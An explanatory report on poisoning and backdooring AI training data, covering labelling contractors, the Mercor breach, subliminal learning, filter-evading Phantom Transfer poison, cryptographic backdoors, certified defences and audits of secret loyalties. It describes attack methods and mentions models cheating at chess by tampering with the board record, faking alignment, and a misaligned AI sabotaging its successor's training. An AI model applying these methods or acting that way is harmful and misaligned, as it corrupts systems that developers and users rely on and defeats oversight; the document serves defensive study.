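AI developers buy much of their labelled data from outside companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which hire people to write and judge examples. Developers also collect votes from users, run automatic checks, and have AI models label data for other models.

### Experts and crowd workers

A program can check whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes this work through a Mercor contractor it calls Katya. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and the criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and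 other workers then reviewed it. Managers never told her whose model she was training.

A dishonest contractor on such a project controls the question, the answer and the criteria. A biased criterion can do more damage than a biased vote, because it affects the score of every answer the model gives to that question. But poisoning enough tasks to be useful takes time. Guo and colleagues needed 200 prompts to plant a backdoor through automatically checked tasks. At three hours a task, one contractor would need 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work, to write that many. Katya's project stopped two days after she started. Contractors who don't know the client also can't easily target a particular developer. A group of contractors could work faster, and so could someone at the labelling company with access to the finished files.

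Honest workers make mistakes too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, the figure was at least 6%. Most of these labels were simple, such as the name of an object in a picture, so the figures are weak evidence of how often experts misjudge a legal memo.

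Some workers have a language model make the judgement for them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study covered one task and a few dozen workers, and summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. Mercor now requires contractors to install monitoring software, which may catch some workers who do this. Still, a developer that pays for human labels may receive a model's labels without knowing which model produced them.

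### The breach at Mercor

In April 2026 Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code was designed to collect login credentials. The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records.

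Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor also faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed material including interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

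All these accounts describe exposed data. None reports that anyone altered a label, but that is weak evidence that nobody did, because an extortion gang has to announce a theft to get paid, while someone who had poisoned a dataset would keep quiet. Credentials that let an intruder read a database may also let them change it. The stolen material could also help a later attacker, since someone who has read a developer's grading criteria knows what the developer rewards and no longer has to mount a black-box attack.

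### Users and automatic checks

Users are the easiest labellers to impersonate, because anyone can open an account. Banerjee and Aarne warn of attacks through user votes, like the one Hillel and colleagues tested. Even when a developer ignores votes, users may still determine what gets labelled. On a later project, Katya judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Her labels may have had poor coverage even if they were accurate.

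On a social network, users can also write the training text. In a separate essay, Banerjee reports that Grok 4 trained on posts from X, many of which contained instructions for getting round chatbots' restrictions, written by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove Grok's restrictions. Banerjee found no evidence that the researcher intended this. Banerjee and Aarne report a deliberate case from 2025, in which the same researcher backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. As with the Pravda network, these accounts alone don't prove that training was the cause.

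A model may be able to falsify what an automatic checker examines. In a test called ctfish, a language model plays chess against a program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. A checker that examined only the final position would label the game a win. That label would be false even though the checker worked as written, because the model being trained had tampered with the evidence.

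### What a list of numbers can teach

AI models label data for other models by writing responses for them to imitate or by judging responses. Developers use AI judges because they are much cheaper and faster than people. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists known weaknesses of these judges, including a preference for longer responses and for text like their own. A person can find such biases by comparing enough of a judge's choices with their own. Inspection is much less effective against subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it.

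Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student was a copy of the original model without the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it showed the teacher's preference for owls. The preference did not carry over when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

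Cloud and colleagues explain this by the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to those parameters. This changes the teacher's outputs on the number prompts by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student that learns to match those outputs changes its own parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the teacher's change and the student's is:

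Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer if the trait affects the numbers at all. The subject of the prompts doesn't matter. A student with different initial parameters has a different J, so learning to match the numbers won't necessarily move it in the direction of Δ. The argument is about parameters and doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait strongly enough to notice.

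### How robust is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. In their experiments on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

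Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained every parameter, although their model had only 160 million. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different initial parameters, training text, sizes and designs. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of students passed this test, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the Qwen and OLMo model families. A shared base model may not be necessary for the effect, but it makes the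 effect much stronger.

A love of owls is a harmless trait that a short instruction can also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits, including a backdoor, in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained a student with the same base model on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. The rate was still 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had never trained on.

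Dubiński and colleagues also made a teacher cheat in every game of the chess test and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before this training. Students trained on numbers from teachers that hadn't been made to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

In both experiments, the students trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the numbers alone. Developers often train small models on a larger model's probabilities, so the setup is realistic, but someone who supplies only text can't use it. With text alone, the results were mixed. A version of the French backdoor that used only the numbers took 4.5 million sequences. But a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained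 on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher trained for that task, with every mention of spelling or counting removed. When the teacher's skill was predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, the student learned the format of the answers from text but nothing about their content.

An inspector who read the teacher's numbers would find nothing wrong, because each list is an acceptable answer to its prompt. So careful reading can confirm that AI-made labels are correct without revealing what a model will learn from them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for.

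Data can have this property without a compromised teacher. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a liking for Wagner, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model adopted a Hitler persona. Researchers also trained a model to behave like the benevolent Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. Neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in the training data, so the model had inferred the connection from its earlier training.

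### When the judge writes nothing

A judge supplies much less information than a teacher. Magistrali and colleagues tested whether a judge's preference labels alone can pass a trait to a student model. A neutral Qwen model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a second copy judged them. For each list, the researchers measured how much an instruction to love cats raised the probability that the judge assigned to it. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Training on these labels made the student more likely to choose cats than a comparison model was, and reversing the labels made it less likely. The effect was similar for lions and weaker for pandas.

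That procedure deliberately isolates the bias, so it shows more about what a hostile judge could do than about what an ordinary one would do by accident. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the judge's whole score as the reward in GRPO. The students had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and wrote numbers or invented words. A judge told to love an animal tended to favour larger or smaller numbers, and the student's preferences shifted slightly towards that animal. Kim and Choi established this effect in 17 of 48 settings, and in several of those the animals the student named did not measurably change. The score was the probability the judge gave to the text, whereas developers usually ask a judge to rate quality. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family.

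For a developer, the main question is therefore whether the labelling model and the model in training share a base. They do when a developer trains several versions from one base and uses one to label data for another. A successor pretrained from scratch has new parameters, and the evidence so far suggests that little would pass to it this way. Outside workers can accidentally recreate the risky pairing by pasting a chatbot's answers into a dataset that its developer then uses to update the same base model.

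### Insiders and AI systems

Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect anyone who poisons it to need inside access. Insiders can study the developer's filters and write data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably check post-training data less thoroughly than web text, where they expect attacks. Employees' access makes success more likely, but the legal penalties are severe, so Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely attackers. Training engineers handle the data directly, and executives may be able to override security rules and explain away unusual access. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers, and a government can recruit an employee.

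Many people outside a developer's staff have inside access to its labels. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Few of them can see a developer's filters, but they can write the data that passes through those filters.

Banerjee and Aarne also count misaligned AI systems, those with goals their developers did not intend, among the possible attackers. Companies already use models to write code and plan to automate AI research with them, so a misaligned model could have many opportunities to tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote probably lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to do this, but expected that to change soon. As evidence, they cite experiments in which models hid their intentions or pretended to share their developers' aims. Such deception would help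 a model sabotage its successor, but it is not itself an example of sabotage.

Banerjee adds that a poisoned model could pass on its backdoor by writing training data for later models. An outside attack on one generation of models could then affect several.

Subliminal learning complicates any estimate based on a model's abilities. Deliberate sabotage requires planning, but a trait can pass from teacher to student without any. Tang and colleagues observed this in a model with 160 million parameters, which is far too small to plan sabotage. A developer might correctly conclude that its model can't sabotage a successor and still transfer an unwanted trait by training the successor on the model's answers. The teacher must already have the trait, though, and in all these experiments the researchers had put it there.

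### Which properties are in doubt

| Source | Integrity | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | In doubt, because contractors, the labelling company's staff and intruders may reach the data | Probably the best available for specialist work, but hard to check | Limited to the questions that clients commission |
| Crowd workers | In doubt, because almost anyone can join and may pass off a model's work as their own | In doubt even on simple tasks | Limited to short tasks that need little training |
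| Product users | Weakest, because anyone can open an account | In doubt, because users may approve a false answer that they like | Broad, but limited to what users happen to ask |
| Automatic checks | Good if the tests are honest and the model can't alter what they check | Good for whatever the test measures | Poor outside mathematics, programming and similar tasks |
| AI models | Depends on everything that went into the labelling model | In doubt, because the same bias can affect every label | Broad, because labels are cheap, but may include cases that the labelling model doesn't understand |

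No source in the table is strong on all three properties. A developer can improve integrity and accuracy by having a few vetted employees write labels by hand and check one another's work, but those employees could produce only a small fraction of the labels that post-training uses. The rest would still come from sources an attacker might reach.

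## What can be proved when part of the data is trusted

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how much a small set of trusted data helps when a much larger set is untrusted. In its semi-verified model, a learner receives n data points. An unknown share α of them comes from the distribution the learner wants to know about, and an adversary who has seen those points chooses the rest. The learner also receives k verified points, which are guaranteed to come from the same distribution.

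Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how long a task takes, and half of them are dishonest. The answers form two groups of 500, one around 20 minutes and one around 60, with the same spread. Either group could be the honest one. Kearns and Li used the same kind of ambiguity to prove their limit on malicious errors. But the developer can narrow the possibilities to 20 and 60, and a single verified answer of 23 minutes is then enough to identify the group around 20 as the honest one.

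List-decodable learning reduces the data to a few candidate answers. The learner must return at most m answers, at least one of which is within a chosen distance of the truth. The list can stay short because every false answer needs a group of data points to support it. If a tenth of the points are real, the attacker can build at most nine other groups of the same size. Fake points hardly change the answer if they are close to the real ones, and otherwise they form a separate group. The number of verified points needed to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m, so a list of 10,000 needs about twice as many as a list of 100.

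### What the guarantee requires

The clearest result of Charikar and colleagues concerns estimating an average in many dimensions. Their algorithm returns a number of candidates proportional to 1/α, and with high probability one of them satisfies:

distance from the true average ≤ C × σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

C is a fixed constant and σ is the largest standard deviation of the real data in any direction. The number of points n must be at least d/α, where d is the number of dimensions. If at least 51% of the data is real, one candidate is enough and the learner needs no verified points.

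With 10,000 dimensions and only 10% real data, the bound is about 5.5σ, ignoring the constant. If the data varies by σ in every direction, a single verified point is typically 100σ from the average. A learner with only verified data would need to average about 330 points to get within 5.5σ. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the untrusted data, and the verified points are needed only to pick the right candidate.

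A more general theorem covers any learning problem with a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global one. For some of these problems, one verified point is enough. But the theorem guarantees little for classification. Charikar and colleagues find that its bound for a standard linear classifier is "essentially vacuous", because a model that gives every input a 50% chance of belonging to each class would also satisfy it. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

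Verified points also have to be typical of the data, so they need coverage as well as integrity and accuracy.

### When nearly all raters are dishonest

The semi-verified model also applies to people who judge a developer's data. In *A Data Prism* (2017), Meister and Valiant consider n yes-or-no questions and a large number of raters, each of whom answers r questions chosen at random. If honest raters make no mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the correct answers whenever the honest share exceeds 1/2^r. If each rater answers ten questions, it is enough for more than one rater in 1,024 to be honest.

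There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions. If the honest share is above 1/1,024, the correct pattern for any ten questions makes up more than 1/1,024 of the answers to them, so at least one other pattern makes up less, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every group of ten leaves a limited number of substantially different sets of answers. The learner can then choose among them using a fixed number of verified answers, however many questions there are.

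This takes an enormous number of raters, more than n^r. For 100 questions and ten answers each, that is 10^20.

A few verified answers can establish that nearly all the statements are true, but they can't identify the false ones. If the untrusted answers show only that no group of ten statements is entirely false, up to nine statements in the whole set may be false. Meister and Valiant show that finding them takes a number of verified answers proportional to n.

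### The price of a more accurate list

Charikar and colleagues' error grows as the share of real data shrinks. Even when the real data follows a normal distribution, the best candidate on a short list can be off by about √log(1/α) standard deviations. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could do better. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, they proved that a list of this length can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε:

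list length = exp(C × log²(1/α) / ε²)

They also proved that no algorithm can succeed with a much shorter list. The list's length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it rises steeply as the allowed error shrinks. If a quarter of the data is real and C is 1, the list has about 7 candidates for an error of 1, about 2,200 for an error of 0.5, and about 10^83 for an error of 0.1. Their algorithm's running time grows even faster than the list, so the result mainly concerns what is possible in principle.

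A longer, more accurate list also improves semi-verified learning, because the learner can use the verified points to choose a better candidate from it. Chen and colleagues report that earlier work left open the lowest possible error for a learner who combines a few verified points with many unreliable ones.

### Votes that a few poisoned examples can't change

A developer with no verified data can still prove some guarantees by assuming a limit on the number of poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so poisoning one example doesn't change where the others go. The k classifiers then vote on every new input.

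Inserting or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. The result therefore can't change if the number of insertions and removals is at most:

certified number = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 621 of 1,000 classifiers vote "dog" and 300 vote "bird", the certified number is 160, because "dog" would still lead by 461 to 460 after 160 changes. Levine and Feizi's rule for breaking ties can reduce the gap by one vote before it is halved. Altering an example counts as two changes, removing the original and inserting a new version.

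The certified number can never exceed k/2, so more protection requires more classifiers. But each classifier then trains on less data and makes more mistakes. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier trained on only about 50 images and was right 23.2% of the time.

Levine and Feizi reduced this problem for an attacker who can only flip labels. The inputs are trustworthy in that case, so every classifier can learn from all of them without their labels. They trained one network on all the unlabelled images to extract useful features, then fitted each classifier to those features using only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, the average classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.2% to 75.8%. Levine and Feizi also assigned images to parts without looking at the labels, so a flip affects one vote instead of possibly two.

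The table shows the largest number of changes at which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified. MNIST has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and GTSRB has about 39,000 images of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Changes allowed | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertions and removals | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
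| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and removals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | Insertions and removals | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | Label flips | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Trusting the inputs helps most on CIFAR-10, where a classifier needs many images to learn what a dog or a bird looks like. In a test with only the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version certified every correctly classified image (95.5% of the total) against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. The images probably fall into two groups without any labels, so the labels are only needed to identify which group is which digit, much like the verified answer in the 20-minute task example.

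The nine certified changes on CIFAR-10 are far fewer than the roughly 50 to 75 images altered in published clean-label attacks. The figure of 392 doesn't apply to those attacks, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. A developer with secure labels but inputs from the web can't use the same shortcut of sharing learned features among all the classifiers, because a single poisoned image could then influence every vote.

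Voting would be very demanding for language models. To certify an answer against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the corpus. A fundamentally better method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting over models trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided each model uses the learning method that needs the least data.

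### One input in a million

Suppose a developer has 10,000 trusted examples drawn at random from ordinary use, and a backdoor trigger occurs in one input per million. The probability that none of the examples contains the trigger is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%

A backdoored model and a clean one will therefore almost certainly look the same on this set. If the model agrees with all 10,000 labels, the developer can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than about 300 inputs per million. A backdoor that affects one input per million is well below that limit. The developer would need about 3 million trusted examples to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once.

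The trusted set lacks coverage of inputs that contain the trigger. The trigger is rare in ordinary use, but an attacker can put it in as many inputs as they like after the model is released.

The guarantees for semi-verified learning don't exclude such a backdoor either. They limit a model's average loss on typical data, and unwanted behaviour on one input in a million barely affects that average. A partition certificate applies to an input with a trigger, but only if the number of poisoned examples is below the number certified for that input.

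### A trainer who hides a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own data, but the company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

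In their first construction, the company adds a checker for digital signatures to the model. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the model's usual answer with the one the company wants.

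Without the secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which this model differs from the original. This holds even if the bank has seen other applications that triggered the backdoor. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who can read the model's parameters might notice the signature checker, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim to hide it from them.

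Their second construction is hidden even from a bank that has all the parameters and the training data. It works for a simple network that assigns random weights to its first layer and trains only the last. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Telling the two apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Adding the secret pattern to an application reverses the model's decision. Anyone who learns of one altered application can reuse the pattern, so this backdoor is easier to copy than the first.

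Secure labels don't help against either construction. In the second, every input and label can be genuine, because the company tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply those numbers and demand proof that the company ran the training program correctly. Further training is a less reliable defense. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that anyone can rebuild a network so that it behaves the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it.

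These results concern dishonest trainers, who have more power than someone who only supplies data. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of poisoned examples.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A developer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this task as a game:

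1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The attacker can write any function of the permitted type and doesn't have to plant the backdoor through training data. A real attacker could usually choose the trigger, but this one can't. Christiano and colleagues impose this restriction because otherwise the attacker could too easily make the two cases indistinguishable.

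Their defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from those labels. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the inputs on which f and f* differ. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer for the input being checked. After repeating this with many fresh samples, the defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

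Whether this works depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The proof shows that the defender's chance of error is at most about 15 × VC dimension × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, that chance is at most about 1.5%. If the VC dimension is 100,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A more flexible function can hide a backdoor more easily because an isolated exception looks less unusual in it.

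Christiano and colleagues also proved that no defender can do much better when the attacker may use any function in the class. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters, so for a large language model the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers. Rare triggers help the defender here because each sample is less likely to include an input that the backdoor affects. In the calculation with 10,000 trusted examples, they were a problem because the developer had to find a trigger rather than judge an input that might contain one.

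The general method can be impractically slow. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small programs, assuming that one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell it from another obfuscated program of similar size that behaves identically. This lets the attacker hide an exception for the trigger in the code without the defender recognising it.

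Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must involve an unusually long series of questions, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for programs that need only a few steps when many operations run in parallel.

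### When the backdoor comes through the labels

An attacker who only poisons data can't write the model's function directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Kaneko argues that such an attacker therefore can't hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, at least from a defender who has enough examples of triggers. The argument applies to attackers who convey the rule only through the labels of their poisoned examples.

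To acquire such a backdoor, a model has to learn the attacker's rule from labelled examples and apply it to new inputs. A defender with as many examples, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training to learn the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large enough. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained by a defender reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, whether a list was a trigger depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights. Neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than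 guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

The argument doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret rule, tamper with training or edit the parameters. It also assumes that the defender already has triggers to learn from. Kaneko tested a defender who had to find them by searching the backdoored model for suspicious strings and observing its answers. This worked as well as having the attacker's own labels when a trigger consisted of one or two strings. When it consisted of three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples. When it consisted of ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

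## Filtering data, recording its origin and auditing the trained model

None of these proofs gives useful protection to a large language model trained on web text, so developers rely on defences without guarantees. They can filter data before training, record what goes into each run, and examine the finished model.

### What filters catch and what they cost

Some filters look for unusual statistics and others for suspicious meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on sets of demonstrations. One filter flags examples containing words that occur far more often in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. Another has a language model read 1,000 examples, list any suspicious themes and remove every example that fits one. Four more convert each example into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and look for examples that form a separate cluster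 or lie far from the rest. When the poison was an ordinary backdoor with the trigger "BadMagick", the first two filters each found every poisoned example.

On clean data, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model 7.8%. A developer can tolerate losing that share of 50,000 demonstrations. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, however, a 3.6% error rate would remove about 400 billion clean tokens, nearly a million for each token in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. Anyone who checked the flagged text by hand would find almost nothing wrong with it.

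Filters also miss some poisoned documents. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the corpus has to submit 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens that a very large model might train on. But the filter makes the attack much harder, because the attacker has to write and place a thousand times as many documents. The calculation assumes that every document has the same chance of getting caught, whereas an attacker who can test drafts against the filter will submit only the ones that pass.

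### Poison written to pass the filter

Draganov and colleagues' attack starts from that position. They told a "teacher" model, usually Gemma-3, to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to the 52,000 general prompts in a public dataset. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. A language model that had been told about the attack then rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any answer in which it detected even slight favour towards the target. They trained other models on what was left and asked them 50 versions of "Name your favourite ___".

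The table shows how often GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini named the target. The first column of results is a baseline, in which the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. In the second, a language model filtered the data using a full description of the attack, including the target. In the third, a language model rewrote every answer.

| Target | Random removal (GPT-4.1 / Mini) | Informed filter (GPT-4.1 / Mini) | Rewriting (GPT-4.1 / Mini) |
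|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% / 66% | 66% / 46% | 44% / 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% / 78% | 64% / 68% | 60% / 24% |
| Stalin | 33% / 59% | 22% / 55% | 8% / 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% / 36% | 56% / 32% | 44% / 52% |

The informed filter flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as such filters flag in clean data. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of both defences marginal, which describes the filter better than the rewriting, since rewriting more than halved the rate in four of the eight cases. They also trained a classifier on examples of the actual poison for all four targets. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin, but GPT-4.1 Mini still named the other targets 34% to 56% of the time.

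Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, this attack also worked well between model families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar associations between topics and turns of phrase, so a fondness for Britain can affect an answer that never mentions Britain. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, contributed more to the effect than prompts with only one reasonable answer.

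The attacker needs control of a large part of the dataset, though. The main experiments used entirely poisoned data, and in a smaller test, success depended on the poisoned share. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A supplier of a whole set of demonstrations could have that much control, unlike someone posting comments on web pages.

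Filters work better when the poison openly shows the unwanted behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. They then had another language model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. With 3.125% poisoned, one of the three given the highest rating was. Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But if only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of missing them all.

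### What a record can show

Filtering doesn't catch data that someone adds afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing datasets on systems where nobody can change a file once it is written, requiring several people to approve any new version, and regularly recomputing each file's hash. The developer should also log every filter and transformation applied to the data, along with the address and date of each web page and the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example.

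An insider could also weaken the filter. Developers can check for this by planting examples that the filter should catch. They can divide the filtering steps between teams so that few employees know how to get past all of them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this secrecy slows down the work, may make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who know the whole system.

Records are most useful after someone discovers an attack. Suppose a developer learns that an employee of a labelling company planted a backdoor. The developer needs complete records to find everything that company supplied and identify each model trained on it, and can then retrain those models without that data. Even good records may not show whether someone secretly added data, because training is partly random and an auditor usually can't get exactly the same model by repeating a run.

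A record can't show that a logged document is harmless. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file, and a note of its origin shows only who supplied it. In one example from Draganov and colleagues' pro-British dataset, the question is to convert 15°C to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". A record could correctly list Gemma-3 as the source of this answer, but the evidence of poisoning is in the instruction Gemma-3 received, which a dishonest supplier would leave out.

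### Questioning the finished model

An auditor with no access to a model's parameters can only give it inputs and read its outputs. Lamerton and Roger tested how well this works on Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that had a secret loyalty to a politician. In conversations that met the condition for the loyalty, the models encouraged extreme action about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

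The researchers used five techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking about hidden loyalties directly, or writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique and model. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty found no evidence of it in any response, and neither did those who also knew which kind of user would activate it. When the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of responses.

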